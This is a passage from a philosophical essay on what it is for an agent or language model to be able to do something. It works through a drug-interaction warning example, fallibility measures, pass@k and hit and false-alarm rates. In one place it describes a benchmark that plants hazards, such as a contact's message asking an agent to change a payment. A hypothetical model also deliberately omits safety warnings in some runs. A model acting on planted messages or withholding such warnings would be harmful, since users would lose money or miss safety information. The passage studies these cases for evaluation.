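In these examples, the chance that S is able to do A equals the chance that S does A, given that S tries. The simple conditional analysis predicts this if the probability of "If S tries, S will succeed" equals the chance that S succeeds, given that S tries.

The rule has exceptions, however. Susie steps into a lift on the ground floor of a three-storey building. Somebody has crossed the wires, so the button for the second floor takes her to the third and the button for the third takes her to the second. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will fail, but she can get there, because she only has to press the wrong button. Mandelkern therefore prefers the revised analysis from the 2017 paper:

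S is able to do A if and only if there is some available action such that, if S tried to do it, S would do A.

Which actions count as available depends on the context. Louise can afford one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 numbers. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that she can win is one in a thousand. If each ticket is a separate option, it is certain that she can win, because she can buy any ticket, including the winning one. Mandelkern thinks the question "Can Louise win?" can be understood either way.

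He admits that the analysis allows too many readings. Suppose that one of ten buttons turns on an autopilot and Jim doesn't know which. The chance that he can turn it on seems to be either 10 per cent or 100 per cent. But if we group the buttons into pairs and count "press seven or eight" as one option, the analysis gives 50 per cent, which nobody would accept. Kearl and Wallace raise a more basic objection in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, arguing that the best recent conditional accounts presuppose the ability to perform basic actions. That may be acceptable in a theory of what "can" means, but such a theory can't explain what abilities are.

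### A weaker and a stronger sense

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks both sides are partly right because "can" is ambiguous. In a 2021 post, *Ability, control, and chance*, he asks whether Cyril, who doesn't know the first ten digits of pi, can recite them. In one sense he can, because he is able to say "three", "one", "four" and the rest. Schwarz calls this an *effective* ability. In another sense he can't, because he doesn't know which words to say. A *transparent* ability requires that knowledge as well. Schwarz thinks such knowledge is the only kind of control that any ability requires, and that only transparent ability requires it.

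He says that in the weaker sense he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, because he only needs to move the pieces in a certain way. In this sense, doing something once proves that one can do it, since anything that actually happens is possible.

Mandelkern argues that a second meaning wouldn't save Control, because if there were one, we could make sense of "There's no chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye, but she might hit it", and we can't. Sentences of this kind do seem better when the problem is missing knowledge. "There's no chance that Cyril can recite the digits, though he might guess them" sounds natural, which supports Schwarz's stronger sense.

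Schwarz is less sure about cases that involve chance. He imagines a machine that fires darts in random directions and will miss the bullseye on its next throw, and he asks whether it can hit the bullseye on that throw. He is somewhat tempted to say yes, but then a program that prints random symbols could presumably translate *War and Peace* into English. He considers excluding remarkable events of very low probability, but that would imply that the machine can hit an unremarkable spot on the wall and not an equally small bullseye.

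### One warning in a thousand

A language model is a much better guide to drug interactions than a random-symbol program, but if it warns in only one sample out of 1,000, we can still ask whether that single success proves an ability. The table shows what each account implies about that model, and about the runs in which the earlier model, which warned 70 times in 100, gave no warning. It assumes that every answer counts as an attempt to answer safely, that the model has no option except to answer, and that the random draw isn't part of the model.

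| Account | The one run in 1,000 that warned | The other 999 runs | A silent run of the 70-in-100 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boylan, before the run | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Boylan, after the run | Able | Not able | Not able |
| Fusco | Not able | Not able | Not able |
| Willer | Not able | Not able | Able, if 70 per cent is a good chance |
| Santorio | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
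| Mandelkern | Able | Not able | Not able |
| Schwarz, weaker sense | Able | Able | Able |

On Mandelkern's revised analysis, the model was unable to warn in the silent runs, which may be surprising given how easily he grants abilities. Success does not cover failures, but the revised analysis does. If the model tried the only thing it could try and didn't warn, then it is false that it would have warned if it had tried. The 70-in-100 model therefore has a 70 per cent chance of being able to warn in a given run, and the silent runs are the ones in which it turned out to be unable to. Boylan's account gives the same result once the run is over.

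On Mandelkern's analysis, the model was able to warn even in a run where it stayed silent, if it could have checked the two drugs against each other and the check would have led to a warning. Fusco would agree if a check always leads to a warning. Santorio lets context decide which background conditions to hold fixed, so if the seed is one of them, the model was able to warn only in the run where it did.

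To call a failure a lapse, we need a sense of ability that an agent can have even while failing. If answering was the model's only option, neither Mandelkern's account nor Boylan's provides one. Schwarz's weaker sense does, but it would make almost every failure a lapse. In that sense a chess beginner is able to beat Carlsen, yet nobody would call the beginner's loss a lapse. Willer's condition fits better. The model that warns 70 times in 100 had a good chance of warning in the runs where it didn't, so those failures can be lapses, but the weaker model's 999 runs without a warning can't be.

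A good chance may not be enough, though. Kenny had an even chance of spelling "seize" correctly, but his wrong guess was hardly a lapse, since he didn't know the spelling. A model that attached warnings to 70 per cent of its answers about any two drugs would be similar. To call a miss a lapse, we should also want the model's good chance to come from information about the interaction, which brings in part of Schwarz's stronger sense. He doesn't think that sense applies to a lift, because a lift can't know anything. Someone who thinks the same of language models will have to describe the requirement without the word "know".

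The choice of sense also affects when it is reasonable to blame people. A developer who can set the seed is like Louise choosing a ticket. One of the 1,000 seeds produces a warning, so in one sense the developer could have made the weaker model warn this user by picking that seed. But she had no way of knowing which seed it was, so it would be unreasonable to blame her for not picking it. If she knew that an instruction to check every drug would make the model warn, she could have produced the warning in the stronger sense too, and it would be much more reasonable to blame her for leaving the instruction out.

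## How abilities come in degrees

Willer's condition separates agents who have a good chance of succeeding from those who don't, but it doesn't measure how good an ability is. A model that warns the phenelzine user 95 times in 100 is better at warning her than one that does so 70 times, even if both have a good chance of succeeding. Austin and a professional golfer may both be able to hole the same short putt, but the professional is much less likely to miss. Storrs-Fox, following Sripada, calls an ability's liability to fail its *fallibility*.

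We can't measure fallibility just by counting failures, because not every failure reflects on the ability. A golfer who misses on purpose to cheer up her opponent hasn't shown that she putts badly. A pharmacist who forgets to check a prescription has arguably shown something about her ability to catch dangerous ones, even though she wasn't trying to catch any. Accounts of fallibility differ mainly in which failures they count. For a model that fails to warn of 30 dangers in 100, that choice can change its measured fallibility from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

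### Jaster's success rate

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, defines the ability to perform an action by how often the agent does what she intends:

An agent is able to perform an action if and only if it performs that action in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to.

A darts player can hit the bullseye if she hits it often enough across those situations, and the higher her proportion of hits, the better her ability. Jaster calls this proportion a modal success rate. It covers possible attempts as well as actual ones, so it differs from her track record, though her track record is good evidence for it.

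Context decides which situations are relevant. Suppose Fred is good at handstands but has a broken arm. He has the general ability because he succeeds in enough situations when we ignore the injury, but he lacks the specific ability because he doesn't succeed in enough of them when we hold the injury fixed. If we hold every fact fixed, only the actual situation is left, and his success rate must be 0 or 100 per cent, as with Honoré's particular "can". A rate can be 70 per cent only if we let something vary, such as the seed.

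How high the rate must be also depends on context. Someone comparing chatbots out of curiosity might say a model with a 70 per cent rate can spot this interaction, while a hospital choosing software for its pharmacy would probably say it can't. On Jaster's account, both could be right.

She lets the quality of a performance count too. Each performance gets a value between 0 and 1, and a failure to perform gets 0. The average of these values over the relevant situations, A, then joins the plain proportion of successes, R, in an overall rate:

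SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

The weights m and n depend on what we care about. Suppose the AI plainly tells the user not to combine the drugs in 40 of the 70 warnings, which score 1, and only suggests asking a pharmacist in the other 30, which score 0.5. If all 100 runs are relevant, R is 0.7 and A is 0.55, so with both weights at 0.5 the overall rate is 0.625. Jaster offers the formula only as a toy model, and she doesn't think the average is always the right value. When we judge an emergency doctor, for example, we may care most about the doctor's worst results.

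Jaster counts intentions rather than attempts because many philosophers regard trying as an action. An account based on trying would then have to explain what it is to be able to try, and then what it is to be able to try to try. Intending isn't an action, so her account avoids this regress. Her definition also avoids the simple conditional analysis's mistake about people who, like Lehrer's Celia, can't try. If we hold fixed that a woman is in a coma, she intends to raise her arm in none of the relevant situations, so there is no proportion to calculate and she lacks the ability.

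### A version for language models

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't want to assume that a model is an agent, and their full definition does without it:

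A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across suitable queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that turns text into scores, so the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the random seed are background conditions. A model therefore keeps a capability even when poor settings hide it, just as someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that ability in a badly lit room.

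The clause about explanation deals with coincidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer 57 is correct but doesn't show that the model can add. To find out whether an output is directed at addition, a tester changes the input. The answer should change if she replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same if she writes "plus" instead of "+". In the drug example, the warning should disappear if she replaces phenelzine with a drug that is safe to take with dextromethorphan, and remain if she only rewords the input.

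Harding and Sharadin recommend applying such a test to each output, discarding the outputs that aren't attempts, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds in the rest. An answer that discusses only the dose and the honey would probably read the same whichever antidepressant the user took, so the tester would discard it.

Harding and Sharadin argue that when developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, they often change how frequently it tries to do something, such as produce hate speech, without changing how well it does when it tries. A company might similarly get more drug warnings by making its model check more often, without teaching it any pharmacology. Harding and Sharadin also say it makes sense to report how often a model tries if we want to know what it will do in practice, and they advise caution about any capability that a model tries to exercise on only a narrow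 range of queries.

Other researchers don't include trying in the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, says a model has a capability if its average score across queries and prompts stays well above a baseline and small rewordings make little difference. All 30 missed warnings would lower that average, including those where the model never looked for an interaction.

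### Failing before trying

Storrs-Fox uses the name Modal Tie for the view that an ability's fallibility is the proportion of failures among the realistic situations in which the agent tries. Jaster's account is a variant that uses intentions instead of attempts. Storrs-Fox thinks all such views face what he calls the Graded Obstruction Problem.

The problem comes from a new version of Celia's case. Emma has no aversion to red sugar balls, and she is certain to get one if she tries. But trying depends on a long series of mental steps, and an error in one of them, such as a moment's distraction, occasionally stops her from trying. Her ability to take a ball is therefore slightly fallible. Modal Tie can't give this result. If it counts any situations in which she tries, it implies that her ability is infallible, because she succeeds in all of them, and if it counts none, it implies that she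 is totally unable to take a ball. Peacocke's repair doesn't help, because there are plenty of close situations in which Emma tries.

Most people can also fail after trying, so Modal Tie wouldn't usually imply that they are infallible. It would still understate how fallible they are, because it excludes every error that comes before the attempt.

The correction is small for sugar balls but could be very large for noticing, since people often overlook things because the question never occurs to them. Suppose a pharmacist catches every dangerous combination when she checks a prescription against the patient's other drugs, but forgets to check one prescription in five. Modal Tie makes her ability to catch dangerous combinations infallible, even though she misses a fifth of them. Looking for occasions on which she tried to notice a particular interaction wouldn't solve the problem, because she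 can try to find out whether there is one, but she can't try to notice that particular one unless she already suspects it.

Jaster could handle the pharmacist in two ways. First, she allows that the relevant intention may sometimes be an intention to do something other than A, provided that doing A would count as a success in response to it. The pharmacist presumably intends to dispense safely every time, and if we count that intention, every forgotten check counts as a failure. Second, Jaster has a separate account of abilities to do things that aren't actions, such as smelling, digesting or unintentionally reading a street sign, which replaces the intention with a trigger. If noticing is more like reading a street sign than like taking a sugar ball, the trigger could be the sight of the two drug names, and every failure to notice would count. Storrs-Fox confines his argument to intentional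 actions, so he needn't object to this second response. He could object to the first, since a sufficiently tired pharmacist may also fail to form the intention to dispense safely, but probably far fewer failures would go uncounted.

Another response is to keep Modal Tie and add a measure of the ability to try or intend. Jaster tentatively suggests measuring the ability to intend something by how often the agent intends it when she has overriding reason to. Storrs-Fox replies that people sometimes don't do what they have overriding reason to do, even though they can. He might have overriding reason to intend to eat his spinach but not intend to, simply because he dislikes it. And someone who can easily form an intention in ordinary circumstances might choke under pressure when the reasons become overriding. Storrs-Fox also questions the need for a two-part account, since we could perhaps apply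 a good account of the ability to try directly to the ability we were interested in.

### Fragility and Fragility Min

Storrs-Fox's own account starts from successes. When someone succeeds at a thing that she can do only very fallibly, she is in some sense lucky, and he calls the degree of this luck the *fragility* of her performance. To find the fragility of a particular performance of F:

1. Take the possible situations close to it, which are roughly those that could easily have come about instead.
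2. Remove any in which the agent intentionally doesn't do F.
3. The fragility is the proportion of the remaining situations in which the agent doesn't do F.

The failures that remain are all unintentional, but they needn't involve an attempt. Storrs-Fox imagines an explosion that destroys his brain three seconds before he would have thought of sipping his coffee. He neither sips it nor tries to, but his not sipping isn't intentional. Emma's moments of distraction count as unintentional failures for the same reason.

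Storrs-Fox excludes intentional failures when judging how fragile a success is. In his example, Bennett, a professional golfer, might easily have missed her putt out of pity for Austin, but that doesn't make her actual success more fragile. He also requires close situations to have similar causal histories. A car nearly hit Bennett on her way to the course, and if it had, she wouldn't have holed the putt. She was lucky, but this doesn't make her success more fragile, because a road accident is too different from the process that led to it. A slight error in the force of her stroke is similar enough to count.

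The principle that Storrs-Fox calls Fragility Min then gets from performances to abilities:

The fallibility of an agent's ability to perform an action is the fragility of the agent's least fragile performance of it across all realistic situations. If the agent performs the action in no realistic situation, the agent is totally unable to perform it.

A situation is realistic if it differs from the actual one only in ways that don't matter to what the agent can do. Situations in which Celia has lost her aversion or grown wings aren't realistic. The agent's desires can usually vary, though. Storrs-Fox has no wish to smash his computer screen, but situations in which he wants to smash it and does are relevant to whether he is able to.

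Using only the least fragile performance, though it may seem generous, avoids a problem that averaging might create. Austin can already hole the putt fairly dependably with an ordinary stroke. If he learns a trick shot that usually fails, he gains an additional, worse way to hole the putt, which surely doesn't make him worse at holing it. But an average over both kinds of shot might imply that it does.

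Storrs-Fox also has a reason from linguistics. The modal analysis, the standard theory of "can", requires only one relevant situation in which the agent succeeds, so it seems to count flukes as abilities. If Storrs-Fox wants to shoot a pigeon on a distant roof, there may be a relevant situation in which he hits it, yet it would usually be false to say that he can. Schwarz and Willer have independently suggested that context restricts which performances count as successes. Storrs-Fox proposes that a hit counts only if it isn't too fragile. "I can hit the pigeon" is then true if the least fragile possible hit is solid enough.

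Fragility Min gives a plausible result for the model that warned once in 1,000 runs. If its other 999 answers were all unintentional misses close to that warning, the warning had a fragility of 99.9 per cent, too high for almost any context. Fragility Min also doesn't require an agent to succeed on the occasion in question, so a model can have a fairly good specific ability to warn and still fail to warn.

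### Counting the phenelzine samples

Suppose we could tell what happened in each of the 100 phenelzine runs, and found this (the figures are again invented):

| What the model did | Samples |
|---|---|
| Considered interactions and warned the user | 70 |
| Considered interactions and gave no warning | 4 |
| Never considered interactions, unintentionally | 20 |
| Never considered interactions, on purpose | 6 |

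In the four runs in the second row, the model reasoned about whether the drugs interact and wrongly concluded that they don't. In the six runs in the last row, it wrote in its reasoning that the user had asked only about a cough and that it would leave other matters to her pharmacist.

If trying here means considering interactions, the model tried 74 times and failed 4 times. Modal Tie therefore puts its fallibility at 4/74, or about 5 per cent. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would also exclude the 26 samples in which the model didn't consider interactions, giving a success rate of about 95 per cent on the rest.

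We can apply Storrs-Fox's account to any one of the warnings by treating the samples as the situations close to it. Removing the six deliberate omissions leaves 94 samples. The model unintentionally failed to warn her in 24 of these, bungling the check in 4 and never beginning it in 20, so the fragility of the warning is 24/94, or about 26 per cent. If the same situations are close to all 70 warnings, every warning is equally fragile, so the lowest fragility is also about 26 per cent. By Fragility Min, this lowest value is the fallibility of the model's ability to warn her.

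A two-part account can reach the same figure. Leaving aside the six deliberate omissions, the model tried in 74 of 94 runs and succeeded in 70 of those 74. Multiplying the two fractions gives 70/94, or about 74 per cent. This supports Storrs-Fox's suspicion that the second part is unnecessary, because we already had to set aside intentional failures to measure the ability to try. Under Jaster's suggestion about overriding reasons, the six deliberate omissions would instead have counted as inability, because the user's mention of phenelzine gave the model the same strong reason to check in all 100 runs.

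The difference between 5 and 26 per cent comes almost entirely from the 20 runs in which the question never arose. An instruction to check every drug would be most likely to fix those runs. But the four checks that the model got wrong suggest that its information about these drugs is patchy.

The user's risk is still 30 per cent, rather than either of these figures, because a deliberate omission also leaves her without a warning. Fallibility and risk can differ much more than this. A model that withheld the warning on purpose in 60 samples, missed it by accident in 2 and gave it in 38 would have a fallibility of only 2/40, or 5 per cent. Its ability would be excellent even though users would get no warning 62 per cent of the time.

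### Whether a model can try or omit on purpose

The calculation assumes that six omissions were intentional. Someone who denies that models have intentions would remove none of them, so the figure would be 30/100. Even someone who accepts that models can have intentions may doubt that the written reasoning records them reliably.

A further difficulty, which would arise for a person too, is that an act can be intentional under one description but not another. Storrs-Fox points out that someone whose dart hits the bullseye may have intentionally hit the dartboard without intentionally hitting the bullseye. In the six runs, the model intentionally left interactions out of its answer, but it never found out that these two drugs were dangerous together, so it is doubtful that it intentionally failed to warn her of this danger. If F is "discuss interactions", the six omissions are intentional and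 we should remove them. If F is "warn her about phenelzine and dextromethorphan", they are arguably unintentional, and keeping them raises the fragility to 30 per cent. The exclusion applies more clearly to a run in which the model recognises the danger and decides not to mention it.

Harding and Sharadin's substitute for trying requires less of a model, but it is hard to apply to a single sample. Their test compares the output before and after a change in the input, but with random sampling the output may change even when the input doesn't. A tester can send both versions of the prompt many times and show that the warnings depend on the drugs. This is good evidence about the answers as a group, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer without a warning was a failed attempt or no attempt at all. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't settle what best explains an output, and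 they think researchers may have to examine the computations inside the model.

Another approach avoids the question of what the model tried to do. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures of multimodal models, compares a model's natural performance on a task with its performance when a tester supplies the correct results of earlier steps. For the phenelzine item, a tester could write the start of an interaction check into the model's context and see how often a warning follows. The rate might differ from the 70 in 74 found when the model began a check unaided. Those runs may have differed in other ways that made a warning more likely, and the tester's version would include runs that would otherwise never have begun a check.

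### Which situations are close

A clear advantage of treating the samples as the close situations is that the proportions are well defined. Storrs-Fox has to assume that proportions among infinitely many possible situations make sense, and he sets aside the question of how. For a model with a fixed prompt and settings, the decoder gives every possible answer a definite probability. These probabilities serve as the proportions, and the samples estimate them.

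But the samples are only one choice of which cases to count as close. The user might easily have misspelled "dextromethorphan", and if the model often misses the danger when she does, its warnings are more fragile than 24/94 suggests. We could also draw the boundary more narrowly. Storrs-Fox requires similar causal histories, and someone might argue that a run that began an interaction check and ended in a warning is similar enough only to other runs that began a check. The 20 unintentional omissions would then drop out, and the fragility would fall to 4/74, the same as under Modal Tie. Storrs-Fox clearly doesn't intend this, because he counts Emma's distraction as close to her successes. Yet some differences in causal history have to matter, or the near miss with the car would count against Bennett's putting. Storrs-Fox says only that closeness is complex and depends on context, so his answer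 to the Graded Obstruction Problem relies on a boundary he hasn't specified.

The choice of realistic situations can change the result even more, because Fragility Min uses the lowest value across those situations. Suppose the model warns 99 times in 100 if the user asks directly whether the cough medicine is safe with phenelzine. If that situation counts as realistic, the model's fallibility is at most about 1 per cent, even for the user who only asked how to treat her cough. Since Storrs-Fox is concerned with specific abilities, we should probably hold her actual wording fixed, along with the company's temperature setting. The model has no control over how she phrases her question, whereas Austin can choose the ordinary stroke over the trick shot.

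## Telling an occasional lapse from a stable gap

The phenelzine figures come from asking one question 100 times. Testers more often ask many different questions once each and count the right answers. A score of 70 per cent on such a test doesn't show whether the model's answers to the same question vary or whether it consistently fails on particular questions. A miss is plausibly a lapse only if the model usually catches that danger.

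### Two models that warn 70 per cent of the time

The two models described earlier both warn in 70 per cent of their answers. On a test of 100 items, all containing a danger, the even model has a 0.7 chance of warning on each item. The patchy model always warns on 70 of the items and never on the other 30.

Two measures of repeated success separate them. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Each follows from p if the samples are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. A single sample fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one succeeds in every other case:

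pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

All k succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

With five samples per item, the two models come apart:

| Model | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |
| Patchy | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The formulas apply to each item separately, and the tester averages the results afterwards. If she put the patchy model's average of 0.7 into the first formula, she would get 99.8 per cent, but the model's actual result cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many samples she takes.

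The even model had a good chance of catching any danger it misses, so each miss meets Willer's condition and can be a lapse. The patchy model's misses are more like those of a pharmacist who never learned about 30 of the interactions. She may be excellent at the other 70, but we wouldn't attribute her misses on those 30 to a slip of attention.

The developers of the two models also face different problems. A developer who runs the test once on the patchy model gets a complete list of its 30 gaps and can work through them. The same test on the even model also produces about 30 misses, but only about 9 of those items will fail again the next time, along with about 21 others. Repairing the listed items one by one would therefore not prevent most later misses.

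Asking every question twice is enough to tell these two models apart. The even model gives one warning and one miss on about 42 items in 100 (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the patchy model never does. If a model warns on an item with probability p, then pass@2 − pass@1 = p(1 − p) for that item. This is the term for variation between answers to one item in the identity from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Averaged over items, the gain from a second sample therefore measures how much of a model's unreliability comes from giving different answers to the same item.

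Asking again in the same chat doesn't produce an independent sample, because the model continues from its earlier answer. At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer each time, apart from rounding effects, so its success rate on any exact wording is 0 or 1, and the even model looks patchy too. Before calling a failure a stable gap, a tester should therefore try several wordings of the item as well as several samples.

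### How many misses make a gap

A hundred misses in a row don't prove that the success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the failures leave reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 samples without a warning, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent. For small n she needs the exact formula, which gives an upper limit of about 53 per cent after four misses in four samples.

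She must then decide how low a rate has to be before the model counts as unable. The decoder gives every token some probability, so a warning is always possible in principle. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, set a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001, and count a question as within a model's capability if the model's success rate on it exceeds that threshold. In their experiments, they drew 256 answers to each question and treated a question with no correct answers as outside the model's capability, because the model's success rate on it was probably below 0.012.

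*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to classify tasks by a model's success rate. A task is in the model's "null set" if the rate is below about 0.023 (3/128, the upper bound on the rate after 128 failures and no successes). It is feasible from 0.125 upwards, where eight attempts produce at least one success on average, and transitional in between. The upper threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but success at a rate of 0.125 still isn't dependable, because all eight attempts fail about 34 per cent of the time.

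Both groups study mathematical problems with answers that a program can check, so a rare success is useful because someone can pick it out from the failures or train the model on it. The phenelzine user gets one answer and can't tell whether it omits anything. A model with a success rate of 0.125 would leave her without a warning seven times in eight. If we used either group's capability threshold to identify lapses, most of the misses we called lapses could come from models that were never likely to warn. Schwarz's weaker sense of ability had the same problem.

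Wang and colleagues also show that a gap can consist of many small unreliabilities. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is well within their null set. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 raises the probability of solving the whole problem to 0.168, which is feasible. They also trained models only on single steps of unfamiliar algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five steps. Success rates on the chains correlated with the products of the single-step success rates, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

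A drug warning may need such a chain of steps. The model has to recall what phenelzine does, recall what dextromethorphan does, connect the two, and mention the interaction in an answer about coughs. A tester who sees only the final answers could find a stable gap even though the model manages each step some of the time. The question of whether a failure is a lapse or a gap then arises again for each step. A failed step might be a lapse if the model succeeds at that step often enough, even though the whole warning was never likely.

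The choice of threshold also affects a dispute in machine learning. Wang and colleagues believe that training with automatically checked rewards can give a model new capabilities, and they model this as the jump from 0.0024 to 0.168. Kim and colleagues found that such training made two small models more accurate without extending what they could solve. By the lowest threshold Kim and colleagues mention, 0.001, a model with a rate of 0.0024 already had the capability before the training.

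Their results also suggest that improving a model's average may not close its gaps. On a 500-question mathematics test, they grouped questions by how often the smaller model had solved them in 256 tries before training. After training, 83.3 per cent of the questions it had solved 65 to 128 times moved into a higher band, but 16.7 per cent of those it had solved one to four times dropped to zero. The training method compares several answers to the same question, and if all of them are wrong, that question contributes nothing to the update. Rewarding a model for warnings might have the same effect on dangers it rarely flags, though nobody can safely infer that from small models doing mathematics.

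### Gaps in kinds of item

A single test item is often too narrow to show the extent of a gap. If a model never warns about phenelzine with aged cheese, a developer will want to know whether it misses all food interactions or only this one. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, define capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items. They group items by the information the model must use, the task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. They note that two models with the same score on a well-known test may fail on entirely different kinds of problem.

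One of their cases shows that a stable failure needn't mean a missing ability. After further training, a model's score on a reasoning test fell by almost half. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because an error in the training set-up had stopped it from learning when to end. Correcting the error, with the training data unchanged, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44. A drug-safety test could have a similar problem if the software cut off long answers and the model put its warnings last. Users would still get no warning, but the people who set the length limit would be at fault.

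### Floor, pass rate and ceiling

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, report three numbers where most testers report one. The *floor* is the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, the *pass rate* is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the *ceiling* is the share of tasks it solves at least once. They illustrate the difference with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In all three cases below, 24 of the 40 attempts succeed:

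| Pattern of success | Floor | Pass rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks always solved, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Six tasks solved three times in four, three solved twice, one never | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Three tasks always solved, five sometimes, two never | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Their experiments test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of nine apps for things like email and payments, and planted up to four hazards around each task. For example, a contact of the user might message the agent asking it to change a payment, or a payment might fail with an error that doesn't show whether the money was sent. Thirteen models attempted every task four times without hazards and four times with all of its hazards. To succeed, an agent has to finish the task as well as notice the hazards, so it can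 fail even when it notices them all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5 per cent of its attempts on the clean tasks and 29.5 per cent on those with hazards. Its ceiling fell from 96.1 to 44.0 per cent, and the difference between its floor and ceiling grew from 9 points to 27. The hazards therefore made it fail many tasks completely and pass others less consistently. Lia and Dipta found that all 13 models lost more tasks to complete failure than to inconsistency.

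These failures cluster strongly by task. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 0.295 on every task with hazards, it would succeed at least once in four attempts on about 75 per cent of them and in all four on below 1 per cent. The actual figures were 44 per cent and about 17 per cent. Its pass@2 was 37.0 per cent, so a second attempt added only 7.5 points. By the formula for two samples, about 36 per cent of the variance in its results was within tasks and 64 per cent was between them.

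The weakest model in the group, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, shows the opposite balance on clean tasks. It passed 33.1 per cent of single attempts, and allowing a second attempt raised that to 48.8 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the variance is within tasks. It is closer to the even model, but with a much lower success rate. A low average alone therefore doesn't show that a model has many stable gaps.

Four attempts are enough for these comparisons between groups of tasks, but too few to judge any one task, because of the 53 per cent bound. The share of hazard tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once was still rising, from 41.2 per cent with three attempts to 44.0 per cent with four. Some of the tasks that Lia and Dipta count as lost capability would presumably have been solved on a fifth or tenth attempt.

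### Hits and false alarms

The test of the two models was seriously flawed because every item contained a danger. A third model that ignored the question and attached a warning to 70 per cent of its answers at random would match the even model on dangerous items, with a success rate of 0.7, a pass@5 of 99.8 per cent and a pass^5 of 16.8 per cent. Every warning would be feasible for it under Wang and colleagues' threshold, even though it detects no dangers.

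To expose it, a tester needs items without a danger and two separate rates:

- The *hit rate*, H, is the share of samples with a warning on items that contain the danger.
- The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of samples with a warning on items that don't.

*Discrimination* is how well the warnings separate the dangerous items from the safe ones. The simplest measure is H − F, which for the random model is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Psychologists often use another, called d′ ("d prime"):

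d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. d′ measures discrimination separately from readiness to warn. A model with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a d′ of about 1.8. If its developer instructs it to be more cautious and the rates rise to 0.9 and 0.3, d′ is still about 1.8. More users get the warnings they need, but the model is no better at distinguishing them from users who don't need warnings.

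This lets us state the requirement that a model's good chance of warning should come from information about the interaction, without using the word "know". Harding and Sharadin's test, which replaces phenelzine with a safe drug, measures the false-alarm rate on a closely matched item. If the model warns 70 times in 100 with phenelzine and twice in 100 with the substitute, its misses with phenelzine may be lapses. If it warns 70 times in 100 with both, its misses are not lapses, because it was not detecting the interaction at all.

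Real systems sometimes resemble the random model. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of published research, describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4o assessed cases of veterans at varying risk of suicide and recommended hospital admission for all of them. It therefore caught every veteran who needed admission, but its false-alarm rate was 100 per cent, and it did not distinguish between those who needed admission and those who did not.

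More often the result falls somewhere in between. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* compared models' ratings with human ratings of 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline. When the models reasoned step by step, they raised the alarm in 44 per cent of ratings where the risk was high (a sensitivity, or hit rate, of 0.44) and 19 per cent where it wasn't (a specificity, or one minus the false-alarm rate, of 0.81). That is a difference of 25 points and a d′ of about 0.7. These figures pool 2,700 ratings, so they don't show whether the models kept missing the same callers.

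When dangers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many useless warnings. Suppose one drug question in 100 contains a dangerous combination, and a model has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Among 10,000 questions, it gives 70 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings are right. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because the pass@k formula applies to false alarms too. At a rate of 0.1, the chance of at least one false alarm in five samples is 41 per cent.

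### One bug and 100 runs

A security researcher's experiment shows how these measures work on a real danger. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, tested several models on a bug he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, which an attacker may be able to exploit. He gave the models about 3,300 lines of code, told them to look for this type of bug, and ran each one 100 times. He also ran o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 100 times on a longer input of about 12,000 lines containing the same bug.

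| Model and input | Runs that found the bug |
|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 in 100 |
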